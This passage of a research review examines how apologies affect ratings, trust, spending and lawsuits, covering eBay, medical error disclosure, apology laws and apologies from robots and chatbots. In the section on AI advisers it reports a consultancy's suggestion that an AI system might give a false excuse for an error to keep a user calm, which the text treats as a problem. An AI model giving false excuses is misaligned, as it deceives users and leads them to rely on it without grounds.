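A field experiment on eBay had the opposite result. For *The Power of Apology* (2009), Abeler, Calaki and colleagues worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on eBay's German site. At the time, eBay let a buyer and seller agree to withdraw a rating. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the firm asked all 632 customers who had rated it neutral or negative to withdraw their rating. It randomly sent each customer an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5.

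The apology led 44.8 percent of the customers who received it to withdraw their rating, compared with 21.1 percent of those offered money. Doubling the sum made little difference (19.3 percent against 22.9 percent), though the larger offer was not trivial, since the average purchase cost €23.20. Customers who had paid more were less likely to accept the money, but the price had no clear effect on their response to the apology.

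The apology did not fix the late delivery or the faulty goods, and the firm admitted no fault. Customers could also see the firm's motive, because the apology came with the request to withdraw the rating. Bad ratings lower a seller's prices and can make it lose its "PowerSeller" status. The argument about free words implies that customers should have ignored the apology. Abeler and colleagues suggest that an apology may trigger a habit of forgiving that is hard to override by reasoning.

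The emails differed in more than the offer of money. In the apology, the firm expressed concern, gave a reason for the problem (in the printed example, the manufacturer had supplied the wrong goods) and said it hoped to resolve it together with the customer. The emails offering money expressed no regret and explained nothing, and Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers may have seen the money as a bribe. No group received a plain request to withdraw the rating, and some of the 44.8 percent might have agreed to one without an apology. The experiment therefore shows that the apology worked better than the offers, but not how much it would have added to a polite request.

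### Apologizing or keeping quiet

A firm that notices a small failure before the customer complains has to decide whether to mention it. The Marketing Science Institute's *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?* describes a five-month field experiment on this choice, which the marketing researchers Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel ran with a restaurant delivery service. When an order was going to be 1 to 15 minutes late, staff either told the customer and apologized before it arrived or did not apologize. The researchers then surveyed customers and tracked their orders for 90 days.

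The researchers had expected that an apology could do worse than silence, because it could lead customers to see a slightly late meal as a failure. Jenkins reports in Belk College's *The Science of Silence* that the data support this for minor failures that customers had not noticed. In such cases, the harm comes from drawing attention to the delay rather than from expressing regret, and it offsets any warmth the apology conveys.

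Other research suggests that customers think better of firms that apologize for trivial mistakes in marketing emails. Science Says, a site that summarizes marketing studies, describes this work by De Kerpel and colleagues, which included a field experiment with 20,640 customers of a footwear company. The two results may be compatible, because a late dinner inconveniences the customer once they notice it, but a slip in a marketing email does not.

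### Why ratings and spending might differ

Together, these studies suggest that apologies change what customers say more readily than what they spend. Comparing their result with the one from eBay, Halperin and colleagues offer one possible reason: customers give up very little by changing a rating. A buyer who withdraws a bad rating loses nothing if the apology was insincere, but a rider choosing how to get to work needs the next car to be on time, and an apology is poor evidence that it will be. On this account, the first view (unearned credit) describes ratings and the second (discounted words) describes spending.

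The gap between satisfaction and spending is only limited evidence that customers see through apologies, because compensation produces a similar gap. In Roschk and Kaiser's comparison, compensation had an effect size of about 1 on satisfaction. In the Uber experiment, the coupon's effect on weekly spending was 32 cents, against a standard deviation of about $66, which is an effect size of about 0.005. What people spend on rides depends mostly on where they need to go, so any response to a single late trip will be relatively tiny. Comparing apologies with money on the same measure is a fairer test. Money did better on spending at Uber and Via, while apologies did better on ratings at eBay.

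The third view, that consideration is part of the service, can also explain why customers report high satisfaction but don't spend more, without supposing that anyone made a mistake. A customer who reports being satisfied with how a firm handled a complaint may only mean that the firm was courteous, and may still reasonably doubt that the next delivery will be on time.

A study shows unearned credit only if an apology improves people's judgment of something the apology didn't change. Two of the results above come close. Considerate staff made the same outcome seem fairer, though their explanations may have justified some of the improvement, and the eBay customers withdrew accurate complaints about goods that were still late or faulty. These results support the first view for ratings, but not decisively. A customer may withdraw a rating as a favour to the seller without thinking any better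 of the delivery, and the firm never asked its customers to rate the goods again.

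## Apologies after medical harm: trust, blame and lawsuits

After a medical error, a patient's trust in the doctor, judgment of the care and intention to sue can each change without the others, but debates about whether doctors' apologies "work" often treat them as one outcome. Suppose a doctor sets a broken wrist badly, the patient needs a second operation, and the doctor says, "I'm so sorry, I should have ordered another X-ray." The patient may trust this doctor more than one who said nothing, but still think the treatment was careless. The patient may also sue whatever the doctor says, because the second operation cost a month's wages.

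Of the three, judging the care is most like rating an AI answer, since an apology doesn't change how well the doctor treated the patient. Researchers have paid more attention to trust and lawsuits. They mostly find that trust rises when doctors apologize and explain themselves fully, but they disagree about how apologies affect lawsuits.

### Ten cases and one sentence of apology

Many US states have changed their laws in the belief that apologies make patients less likely to sue. Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*. They took ten posts from Reddit's medical forums describing care that had gone badly, five with severe damage and five with less. They removed personal details and expressions of feeling, and rewrote every post so that the patient was the writer's mother or father. Each case had four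 versions. One contained no apology, and each of the others added one sentence in which the medical staff expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to repair the situation.

In the first of two experiments, 395 US adults each read four of the 40 texts for £0.55. They rated the physical and emotional damage on seven-point scales and their intention to sue on an eleven-point scale. Each extra point of physical damage was associated with 0.76 more points of intention to sue, and each extra point of emotional damage with 0.84 more. None of the three apologies made a significant difference.

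The model allows the effect of an apology to vary with the damage. For a case rated 4 on both damage scales, it predicts an intention to sue of 3.75 without an apology, 3.86 after remorse, 3.89 after an admission of responsibility and 3.48 after an offer of repair. One more point on both damage scales would add 1.6 to the predicted intention.

In their second experiment, Arbel-Groissman and colleagues asked participants to choose between cases instead of rating them. They paired each text with every text about a different medical case, which made 720 pairs, and five people judged each pair. The 720 participants chose which case involved more physical damage, which involved more emotional damage, and in which they would be more likely to sue. For the choice about suing, physical damage had a coefficient of 0.44 and emotional damage 0.31. The coefficients for the three apologies were between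 0.00 and 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03.

There were two exceptions, and chance could explain both. In the second experiment, physical damage mattered slightly more when the staff had admitted responsibility (P = 0.04). But the models for the two experiments contain 18 terms involving an apology, and about one of those should fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. When the researchers analyzed the ten cases separately, an apology was related to intention to sue in one of them, a hospital's diagnostic error that left permanent damage. Even if apologies had no effect, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one such result in ten tests. Arbel-Groissman and colleagues accept that apologies might help in some cases but decline to generalize from this one.

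The format is very close to the rating of AI answers. Paid crowdworkers read short texts about somebody else's trouble and either scored them one at a time or chose between two. The researchers even used the Bradley–Terry model to check the second experiment. But a rater of the two tip replies judges the reply that contains the apology, while these crowdworkers judged whether an injury called for a lawsuit, and the apology was one sentence in a relative's account of it. The researchers didn't ask what the crowdworkers thought of the doctor, and a reader could have thought much better of the doctor and still have chosen to sue.

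Participants also never chose between two cases that differed only in whether there was an apology. If one parent has permanent damage and the other a temporary problem, a sentence of remorse is unlikely to change the choice. The design can still detect an apology's effect if it matters across many comparisons, but it is poorly suited to detecting an effect that matters only when the cases are otherwise about equal.

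The main models also hold the damage ratings constant, which could hide part of an apology's effect. If remorse made the emotional damage seem smaller, and that made people less inclined to sue, the change would appear in the models as an effect of the damage, not of the apology. The tests of individual cases reduce this concern, because the researchers ran them with and without the damage ratings and found only the one exception either way.

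Arbel-Groissman and colleagues also looked outside the experiments, at 3,815 Reddit posts about disappointing care. In 55 cases, the poster later asked about the same incident in a legal forum. Given one post that led to a legal question and one that didn't, a model trained on the posts' wording would rank the first higher about 78 percent of the time. However, only 51 posts seemed to mention an apology from the medical staff. If those led to legal questions at the same rate as the rest, fewer than one would be expected to do so, which makes the posts weak evidence about apologies in either direction. The experiments are much stronger evidence, at least about one-sentence apologies.

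### Trust rises, but with more than an apology

Experiments that ask people about the doctor usually find that an apology has an effect. Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004), in *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, mailed questionnaires to 1,500 members of a New England health plan, and two-thirds replied. Each questionnaire described either a failure to check for a penicillin allergy or poor monitoring of an epilepsy drug, with a life-threatening or less serious outcome. In the conversation with the patient that followed, the doctor either accepted responsibility and apologized, or expressed regret but did neither.

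People who read the full apology reported more trust and satisfaction and were less likely to say they would change doctors. They were also less likely to say they would seek legal advice, but only in one of the four combinations of error and outcome. Both doctors expressed regret, so Mazor and colleagues measured the effect of adding an admission and an explicit apology. The difference in trust fits the argument, drawn from Ho's signalling model, that people have more reason to notice an admission than words that carry no risk for the speaker.

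The largest effects come from a South Korean study, *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents* (Ock, Choi and colleagues, 2018). Interviewers questioned 700 members of the public, each of whom read eight hypothetical cases. The harm was minor or major, the medical error was clear or unclear, and the doctor disclosed the incident fully or not at all. The table compares the effect of disclosure with the effect of the harm's severity.

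| Outcome | Full disclosure, compared with none | Major harm, compared with minor |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the doctor (scale of 1 to 10) | +1.24 points | −1.85 points |
| Judging the event a medical error | odds × 0.63 | odds × 3.48 |
| Willingness to see the doctor again | odds × 2.66 | odds × 0.21 |
| Intention to sue | odds × 0.41 | odds × 23.08 |
| Intention to start criminal proceedings | odds × 0.44 | odds × 13.21 |

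An odds ratio of 0.41 means that if half of the readers would sue a doctor who disclosed nothing, 29 percent would sue one who disclosed fully. Disclosure also lowered the compensation people expected by an average of 16.4 million won, or by about half in a second calculation that gives less weight to very large sums.

The Korean doctors did far more than apologize, which may explain why this result seems to directly contradict Arbel-Groissman and colleagues. Full disclosure meant explaining what had happened, expressing sympathy, promising an investigation, apologizing, guaranteeing reasonable compensation and assuring the patient that it would not happen again. A patient who expects fair compensation has less need of a lawyer. The survey design may also have enlarged the effects. Everyone read cases with and without disclosure, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing.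 Reading the no-disclosure cases first lowered trust by 0.32 points, about a quarter of the effect of disclosure.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to unearned credit. What the doctor said after the event made people less willing to call it an error. That may be reasonable when the error was unclear, because an explanation can show that the doctor did nothing wrong. It would be harder to justify when the error was plain. Ock and colleagues estimate one effect across both kinds of case, so readers can't tell from their figures how much of it was a justified change of mind and how much was undue leniency.

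Experiments seldom test an apology alone, for the practical reason that a realistic conversation about medical harm includes much else. Sattar, Johnson and Lawton (2020), in *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, reviewed 15 interview and focus-group studies on the disclosure of medical harm. Patients and families wanted information, sincere regret and a promise of improvement. Doctors and nurses also combine these when they disclose an error. Shannon, Espin and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, filmed 49 teams as they told an actress about an insulin overdose or a lost tissue sample. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and contained three apologies on average, along with discussion of the facts, the patient's distress and plans for prevention.

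### Did the doctor apologize, or only seem to?

In *Disclosing medical errors to patients*, Wu, Huang and Stokes (2009) showed volunteers videos of doctors telling patients about an error. The volunteers responded more favourably to doctors who apologized and took responsibility, but their responses depended more on what they thought the doctor had said than on the doctor's actual words.

In this experiment, described in *Apologizing for medical errors may not stop you from being sued* (Adams, 2009), 200 people from Baltimore watched one of three errors, among them a chemotherapy dose ten times too high. Among viewers who thought that the doctor had apologized and taken responsibility, 81 percent trusted the doctor and 56 percent would have recommended the doctor to others. These are the figures that circulate, but they are based on viewers' impressions of whether the doctor apologized. Viewers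 who already liked a doctor may have been readier to report an apology, as the halo effect would predict. Determining whether apologizing increased trust would require comparing viewers by the script they actually saw.

Perceived empathy raises the same difficulty. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarizes a simulation study in which perceived empathy was important for patients' anger, desire for compensation and intentions towards the doctor. The severity of the error also influenced the decision to seek compensation. Unlike severity, which the experimenter can set, perceived empathy is partly the viewer's own reaction.

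### Strangers who rate the apology

Most of these participants imagined themselves or a parent as the patient. Two other studies asked people to judge what a doctor or clinic had said to someone else, which is closer to what a rater does.

For *Error disclosure*, Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from an app that trains doctors to talk about mistakes. In the app, an actor plays a woman whose doctors overlooked a worrying mammogram for a year. She asks whether the lump was visible on the old scan, then becomes tearful, and finally says that she no longer trusts the medical system. The researchers had recordings of 102 trainee doctors replying to each of these prompts. Panels of eight to ten crowdworkers had scored every reply from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for accountability, honesty, apology, empathy, caring and overall quality. The researchers then worked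 out how the average score varied with what the doctor had said:

| Content of the reply | Question about the scan | Tears | Mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 0.34* | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | 0.48* | 0.18* | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.05 | 0.21* | 0.36* |
| What the old scan showed | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Next steps in care | 0.12 | 0.18* | 0.17* |

The figures are differences in points on the five-point scale, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences. An apology in the first reply was associated with a score 0.34 points higher, or about 0.7 of the standard deviation between doctors. Telling the woman what the old scan had shown, as she had asked, made no difference to the score.

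That pattern could come partly from the scoring form. Apology was one of the six qualities that the crowdworkers scored, and medical accuracy was not, so they were right to give some credit for an apology. But the form alone can't easily explain 0.34 points. The score is an average of six items, so an apology that improved only the apology item would have had to raise it by two points out of a possible four. Apologizing must also have raised the scores for other qualities, unless the doctors who apologized were better in other ways. They may well have been, since nobody assigned the apologies at random. For example, doctors with kind voices may also tend to apologize. The crowdworkers heard those voices, but the analysis used only transcripts, so it couldn't account for tone of voice.

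In the second and third replies, an apology no longer made a significant difference, while empathy counted for more. Grossniklaus and colleagues suggest that an apology loses value when it comes late. Another possible reason is that each kind of wording did best when it suited what the woman had just said. Her first question exposed a mistake, and her later remarks expressed fear and mistrust. If so, the crowdworkers were responding to what she needed, as we would expect if consideration is part of the service. Earlier research on the same app found crowdworkers' ratings consistent with those of patients harmed by medical care, so being outsiders did not seem to change their judgments much.

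In the other research, the outsiders read an apology for something the clinic had done correctly. Turner, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Reversing the Antibiotic Resistance "Yelp Effect"*, showed 216 people a bad online review of an urgent-care clinic by a patient who had a cold and a sore throat and wasn't given an antibiotic. Some participants saw no reply from the clinic, while others saw an apology, a warning about the dangers of antibiotic resistance, or an appeal to guilt about making resistance worse.

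Participants who read the apology rated the message 3.86 on average for favourability, compared with 2.90 in the group that saw no reply, though the second figure is hard to interpret because that group had no reply to rate. The apology did not significantly change how credible they thought the clinic was (3.71 against 3.65), and their average willingness to go there was slightly lower (3.36 against 3.56). The warning about resistance scored higher than the apology on both favourability (4.44) and willingness to visit (3.89). Like a user who objects to a correct tip, this reviewer had no good grounds for complaint, and the clinic did better by giving its reasons than by apologising.

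In a second experiment, with 390 people, the review came from the parent of a sick child. Again the apology did not significantly raise the clinic's credibility, although the average was higher (2.92 against 2.51). Its effect on willingness to visit depended on whether readers had children. Among people without children, average willingness rose from 2.69 without a reply to 3.56 with the apology. Among parents, who had more reason to worry about a child's treatment, it was 2.52 without a reply and 2.31 with the apology. The other two replies did about as well as the apology with non-parents, so any reply may have been enough to make these readers more willing to visit.

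In the first experiment, readers liked the apology but didn't think any better of the clinic. That counts against a strong halo effect, though the samples may have been too small to detect a weak one.

### Apology laws and hospital programmes

Economists have used state laws on apologies to study real lawsuits, which are better evidence than imagined ones. According to McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, 39 states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. States passed these laws in different years, so researchers can compare claims under the laws with claims elsewhere.

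Two teams reached opposite conclusions about apology laws. Ho, the economist behind the signalling model, and Liu found in *Does Sorry Work?* (2011) that the laws reduced payments. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a research review, puts the reduction at $32,342 per case, or 13 percent. McMichael and colleagues found no substantial effect for doctors who regularly perform surgery. For other doctors, they found that the laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment.

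Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Ho and Liu used a national register that contains only cases in which the patient received money. The average payment there can fall because each patient receives less, or because more small claims end in a payment. McMichael and colleagues used an insurer's private records to examine both how often doctors faced a claim and how much the claims cost.

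They explain their result by what patients know. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks, whereas other patients may not realize that anyone made a mistake until the doctor apologizes. An apology can then reveal grounds for a lawsuit, much as apologizing for a slightly late meal can draw attention to the delay. Van Horn offers another reason in Claims Journal (2019): "people sue for money". That would explain apologies having no effect, but only the argument about information explains why lawsuits became more common.

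Both teams observed a change in the law, not the apologies themselves, and a law can affect payments without changing what doctors say. A patient who can't use an apology as evidence has a weaker case and may settle for less, even if the doctor says exactly what he or she would have said before. In *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu nevertheless treat the fall of about $32,000 as the effect of apologizing. For that to be true, the laws would have had to prompt many apologies that doctors would not otherwise have made. Even if each of these reduced a typical payment to nothing, lowering the average by 13 percent would take extra apologies in 13 percent of cases. If each halved the payment, the figure would be 26 percent.

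Hospitals with disclosure programmes know that their staff apologized, but they also offer more than an apology. According to Shannon and colleagues, the programmes aim to identify harm early, keep patients informed, work out how to prevent a recurrence, support everyone involved and offer redress before the patient demands it. MDLinx's *How to apologize for medical errors without implicating yourself* reports that one such programme, at two Massachusetts hospital systems, handled 989 events between 2013 and 2015 without an increase in lawsuits. This should reassure hospitals that fear honesty will bring more claims, but no hospital ran the rest of the programme without the apology, so we can't tell what the apology contributed.

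Many patients in these programmes also value being listened to. Researchers interviewed 27 patients, three relatives and ten staff at three hospitals that offer compensation when poor care causes harm. Michelle Mello, the senior researcher, told Stanford Law School that many patients and families need doctors "to stop talking and listen attentively" to how the event affected them. All of the patients had either accepted a settlement or run out of time to sue, so their accounts concern how the hospital treated them and provide little evidence of why other patients go to court.

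## Apologies from chatbots and other machines

Most people doubt that a chatbot can feel regret. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants whether chatbots have things like intentions, consciousness and emotions, the average answer was 2.4 on a seven-point scale. A chatbot's apology should therefore do very little if apologies work because the listener believes the speaker is sorry. It might still work if people follow a script in which an apology leads to forgiveness, as Darby and Schlenker suggested.

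### Does the listener have to believe in the feeling?

People will retaliate against a machine even though it can't suffer. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. Resentment therefore doesn't seem to require an offender with feelings, but forgiveness might, because an apology is supposed to express a feeling.

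*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* reports an experiment in which 400 people recruited online worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake, depending on the group, it apologized ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent. The fifth group's robot made no mistakes. Before the task, participants had rated how capable they thought the robot was of experiencing things such as fear and pain, and of planning and controlling itself.

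Apologies did more for trust among participants who thought the robot more capable of feeling. Beliefs about its ability to plan made no significant difference. This seems to support the idea that an apology needs a feeling behind it, but denials, which express no regret, also worked better with participants who attributed feelings to the robot. These participants may have been more willing to accept the robot's account of what went wrong. The researchers also measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so some other difference between the participants could explain the result.

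The researchers used the silent robot mainly to confirm that mistakes lowered trust, and then compared the apology, the denial and the promise with one another. Comparing the apology with silence could have shown how much apologizing affected trust.

Knowing that AI wrote an apology can make it seem less sincere. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes an experiment in which 546 people, mostly students, played an instructor reading an apology from a student. Some of the messages came with signs that AI had helped write them. The clearer the signs, the less sincere the apology seemed, and the signs accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in sincerity ratings. This finding may not apply to a chatbot apologizing for its own wrong answer, because the chatbot isn't avoiding a personal duty as a student who lets software write an apology is. Raters also know from the start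 that AI wrote everything they read, so this doesn't come as an unwelcome surprise.

### Three mistakes and three apologies

In an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, paid participants chose between pairs of chatbot replies, much as raters of AI answers do. The 162 participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific, read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gives the wrong time for a booking. In another, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the third, the chatbot cites an article on mindfulness that doesn't exist.

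Each time, Alice points out the problem and the participant chooses between two of three replies. The rote reply says "I'm sorry" and gives the correction. The explanatory reply adds a cause. In the booking case, the chatbot didn't allow for the time zone. The empathic reply begins "I'm so sorry" and adds a sentence about the effect on Alice, such as the confusion and inconvenience the mix-up might have caused. The correction is the same in all three. Each participant saw every pairing of the three apologies for each mistake, and the analysis covered 1,326 comparisons.

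| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| All mistakes together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

Ashktorab and colleagues report participants' reasons as percentages of each type of apology's wins or losses. Those percentages imply that explanatory apologies won about 60 percent of their comparisons, empathic ones 49 percent and rote ones 41 percent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an explanatory apology would beat a rote one about 62 percent of the time. This is slightly more than the invented 60–40 split for the two tip replies, but here the winning reply also contained an explanation.

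Participants who chose an explanatory apology most often said they appreciated the explanation (51 percent of choices). Those who chose a rote one liked its brevity (61 percent). Those who chose an empathic one mentioned its recognition of the error's effect on the user (26 percent) or its sincerity and warmth (25 percent).

Participants' reasons for rejecting an apology are more direct evidence of whether people discount a machine's regret. When they turned down an empathic apology, they objected to needless information 14 percent of the time, but to false or simulated emotions only about 2 percent of the time. Participants who thought chatbots less capable of understanding feelings, telling right from wrong and making plans were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that such people may value a considerate manner because it makes up for what the chatbot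 lacks. Their preference is hard to reconcile with the warehouse result, although choosing the better of two apologies is different from trusting a robot again. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots also tended to favour empathic apologies, while those who didn't tended to favour rote ones.

The explanation did badly for the biased advice because it attributed the bias to the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse for sexism. Others saw little to apologize for. In 40 percent of their comments on this case, participants described the mistake as minor, and a few thought Alice was being too sensitive. For the invented article, nobody seemed sure what would make a good apology, though participants were less willing to trust the chatbot again after that mistake than after the wrong booking time.

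Preferring the explanation in the booking case makes sense because Alice could use it to check her other bookings for the same problem. Participants also preferred the empathic apology to the rote one, although its sentence about inconvenience added nothing to what Alice knew about her booking. They weren't wrong, because the researchers asked which reply they preferred, not which was more accurate. The result fits the view that consideration is part of the service, but sympathy could also have led participants to give the reply credit for better work when the work was the same.

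Every version in the experiment included an apology. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding a version without one in future, partly because some participants found the replies too long.

Participants may also have partly rewarded longer replies for seeming more thorough. In the booking case, the rote reply has 11 words, the empathic one 23 and the explanatory one 27. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the biased-advice case the empathic apology beat a longer explanatory one.

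Alice answered that it sounded right and thanked the chatbot whichever reply the participant chose, so participants had no reason to doubt any of the corrections. An experiment on unearned credit would need to include some wrong corrections, to test whether an apology made people less likely to notice the errors.

### An adviser that apologizes after a bad estimate

Experiments on advice can include mistakes that have bad consequences for the participant and can measure whether people keep using the adviser. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence* by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two such experiments. Participants looked at pictures of people and estimated their weight, or how attractive others would find them, with advice from either an AI system or a human expert. After some accurate estimates, the adviser gave a badly wrong one, then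 offered no apology, a simple apology, or an apology with a reason for the error.

The researchers measured reliance by the weight that participants gave to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

After an adviser made an error and apologised, the weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 on average when the adviser was an AI system and by 0.34 when it was human. This weight is how far people move from their own guess towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If you guess that someone weighs 70 kilograms, the adviser says 80 and you settle on 78, you give the advice a weight of 0.8. After the average drop, you would settle on 73.5 kilograms with the AI adviser and 74.6 with the human.

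A simple apology from the AI system did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence. This study is a clearer test of regret alone than Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment because it includes a group that received no apology. The result supports the argument that people discount words that take no effort to say. However, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites five earlier studies in which expressing regret helped trust to recover.

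Giving a reason for the error helped only when participants were estimating weight, which had a right answer. In that task, their reliance on the AI system recovered more when it blamed an outside cause than when it blamed itself. When blaming itself, the system said that it did not yet support certain features of the image, and when blaming an outside cause, it said that the information fed into it had not included similar images. Both reasons imply that the error was confined to unusual images, so the difference in reliance probably came from whom the participants blamed. According to OwnYourAI, people assume that an AI system's competence is fixed. If they do, a limitation of the system would make them doubt every later estimate, while a gap in its data might not.

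That inference is sensible only if the reason given is true. If a system always blamed its data, people would start relying on it again even though it had become no more accurate. This credit would be unearned and could mislead people. OwnYourAI raises this problem, but also suggests that a false excuse might be permissible where it helps the user, for example by keeping a driver calm.

### Should a machine blame itself?

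Other experiments have found that machines do better when they accept blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), Mahmood, Fung and colleagues studied voice assistants that apologized for their errors. The 37 participants thought an assistant was more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when it apologized sincerely and accepted the blame than when it shifted the blame to others. The higher rating for intelligence fits the halo effect, because a sincere apology doesn't make an assistant more intelligent. However, the experiment was small, and it compared good apologies with evasive ones, which participants may have rated lower because they disliked the evasion.

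*Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes two further studies in which robots restored more trust by blaming themselves. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, by Chen, Luo and Yin, finds mixed results across the research as a whole.

Appearance may explain some of this disagreement. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming something else. A robot that says it was too timid to ask a question sounds like a person with a fault it could correct, while software that estimates weight from a picture sounds more like a tool with a defect. A chatbot writes like a person, but many of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants described it as just a program, so it is unclear which pattern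 applies.

The kind of mistake may matter too. Blaming an outside cause worked well after a bad estimate of weight, but blaming the training data was poorly received after the chatbot gave sexist advice. When a mistake shows a lack of skill, people want to know whether it will happen again. After an offensive remark, they may care more about whether anyone accepts that it was wrong.

### Liking the machine and using it again

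An apology seems to improve people's liking for a machine more readily than their opinion of its abilities. In the robot research reviewed by Ashktorab and colleagues, people generally found apologetic robots more likeable and were more willing to use them again. Robots that also set out a plan to correct the error seemed more capable. The plan would have added less if being likeable strongly raised a robot's other ratings.

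The effort behind an apology can matter even when a machine delivers it. Okada, Kimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Two is better than one*, reasoned that an apology would seem to take more effort if a second robot joined the one that had made the mistake. In a web survey, people preferred the apology from two robots. The second robot feels no more regret than the first, but bringing it over takes a shop some time and trouble. A chatbot can't easily do the same, because writing a longer apology takes it almost no extra effort.

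People's stated trust in a machine can also differ from how they use it. In an online experiment reported by TU Dortmund, 261 participants used a conversational AI system that failed and then tried to regain their trust. Human-like responses and explanations of the failure restored stated trust about equally well, but more of the participants who received explanations kept using the system. Apologies to customers likewise changed what they said more readily than what they spent.

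### When a chatbot's sympathy backfires

Han, Yin and Zhang ran three experiments, published in the journal MIS Quarterly, on customers dealing with a service chatbot after something had gone wrong. The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) summarizes the results. When the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored their frustration, customers thought it less competent, rated the service lower and were less satisfied. The same kind of empathy from a human employee still helped. One of the experiments used a live chatbot built on a large language model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on prepared scripts. The university gives no effect sizes, so the harm could be large or barely noticeable.

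The researchers attribute the harm to psychological reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their sense of control or oversteps a boundary. In their view, the customers disliked the idea of a machine reading their emotions. Yin told the University of South Florida that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive and undermine trust."

The effect of a chatbot's sympathy may depend on what the sympathy is about. In an earlier conference paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) distinguished sympathy for a customer's bad experience with a purchase from sympathy about the chatbot's own failure. They proposed that sympathy about the purchase makes a chatbot seem warmer and improves ratings of the service, while sympathy about its own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers those ratings. Their laboratory experiments gave what they call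 suggestive evidence for both proposals.

Suppose a customer complains to a shop's chatbot that a washing machine is two weeks late. If the chatbot replies, "That must be a real nuisance," it is sympathizing about the delivery. If it then misunderstands the order number three times and says, "I understand how frustrating I must be," it draws attention to its own incompetence. By this reasoning, sympathy suits a user who is having a miserable week better than one who has just received wrong advice from the chatbot.

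However, Ashktorab and colleagues' participants preferred an empathic apology to a rote one for the wrong booking time, which was the chatbot's fault. Han and colleagues' customers received the sympathy themselves and judged it on its own, while Ashktorab and colleagues' participants read sympathy addressed to Alice, next to a two-word apology. An outsider is less likely to feel that a chatbot has intruded on their emotions, and a bare "I'm sorry" can look curt beside a fuller reply. If this explains the conflicting results, raters could reward sympathetic wording that actual users would find irritating. Nobody has tested this by giving the same replies to both raters and users.

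### A warm tone and a wrong answer

None of these experiments shows whether a pleasant manner makes people accept false information. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied that question in *The Decision to Verify*, using general warmth instead of apologies. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots before they answered.

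About half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and the rest got a warm one. The researchers had the neutral answers rewritten to create the warm ones, adding emotional words, emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer to continue at the end. The facts stayed the same, so the two versions are close to a matched pair. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8.

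When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose its answer (coefficient 0.72, P = 0.03). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67 percent chance of agreeing with the warm one. When the chatbot was right, the effect was almost as large (coefficient 0.66) but narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not just when it was wrong. That is still a problem, because a tone unrelated to accuracy shouldn't make an answer more convincing.

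Even so, warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had two wrong options besides the chatbot's, so some of the people whom warmth persuaded might have chosen a wrong answer anyway. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

Participants' doubts about the chatbot mattered more than its tone. The odds that they accepted a wrong answer fell by about 85 percent for each standard deviation increase in how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. They rated the difficulty after answering, though, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong. Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people consulted other sources. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, which suggests that checking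 depended mostly on personal habit.

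## Do raters of AI answers already favour warmth, and what does training make of it?

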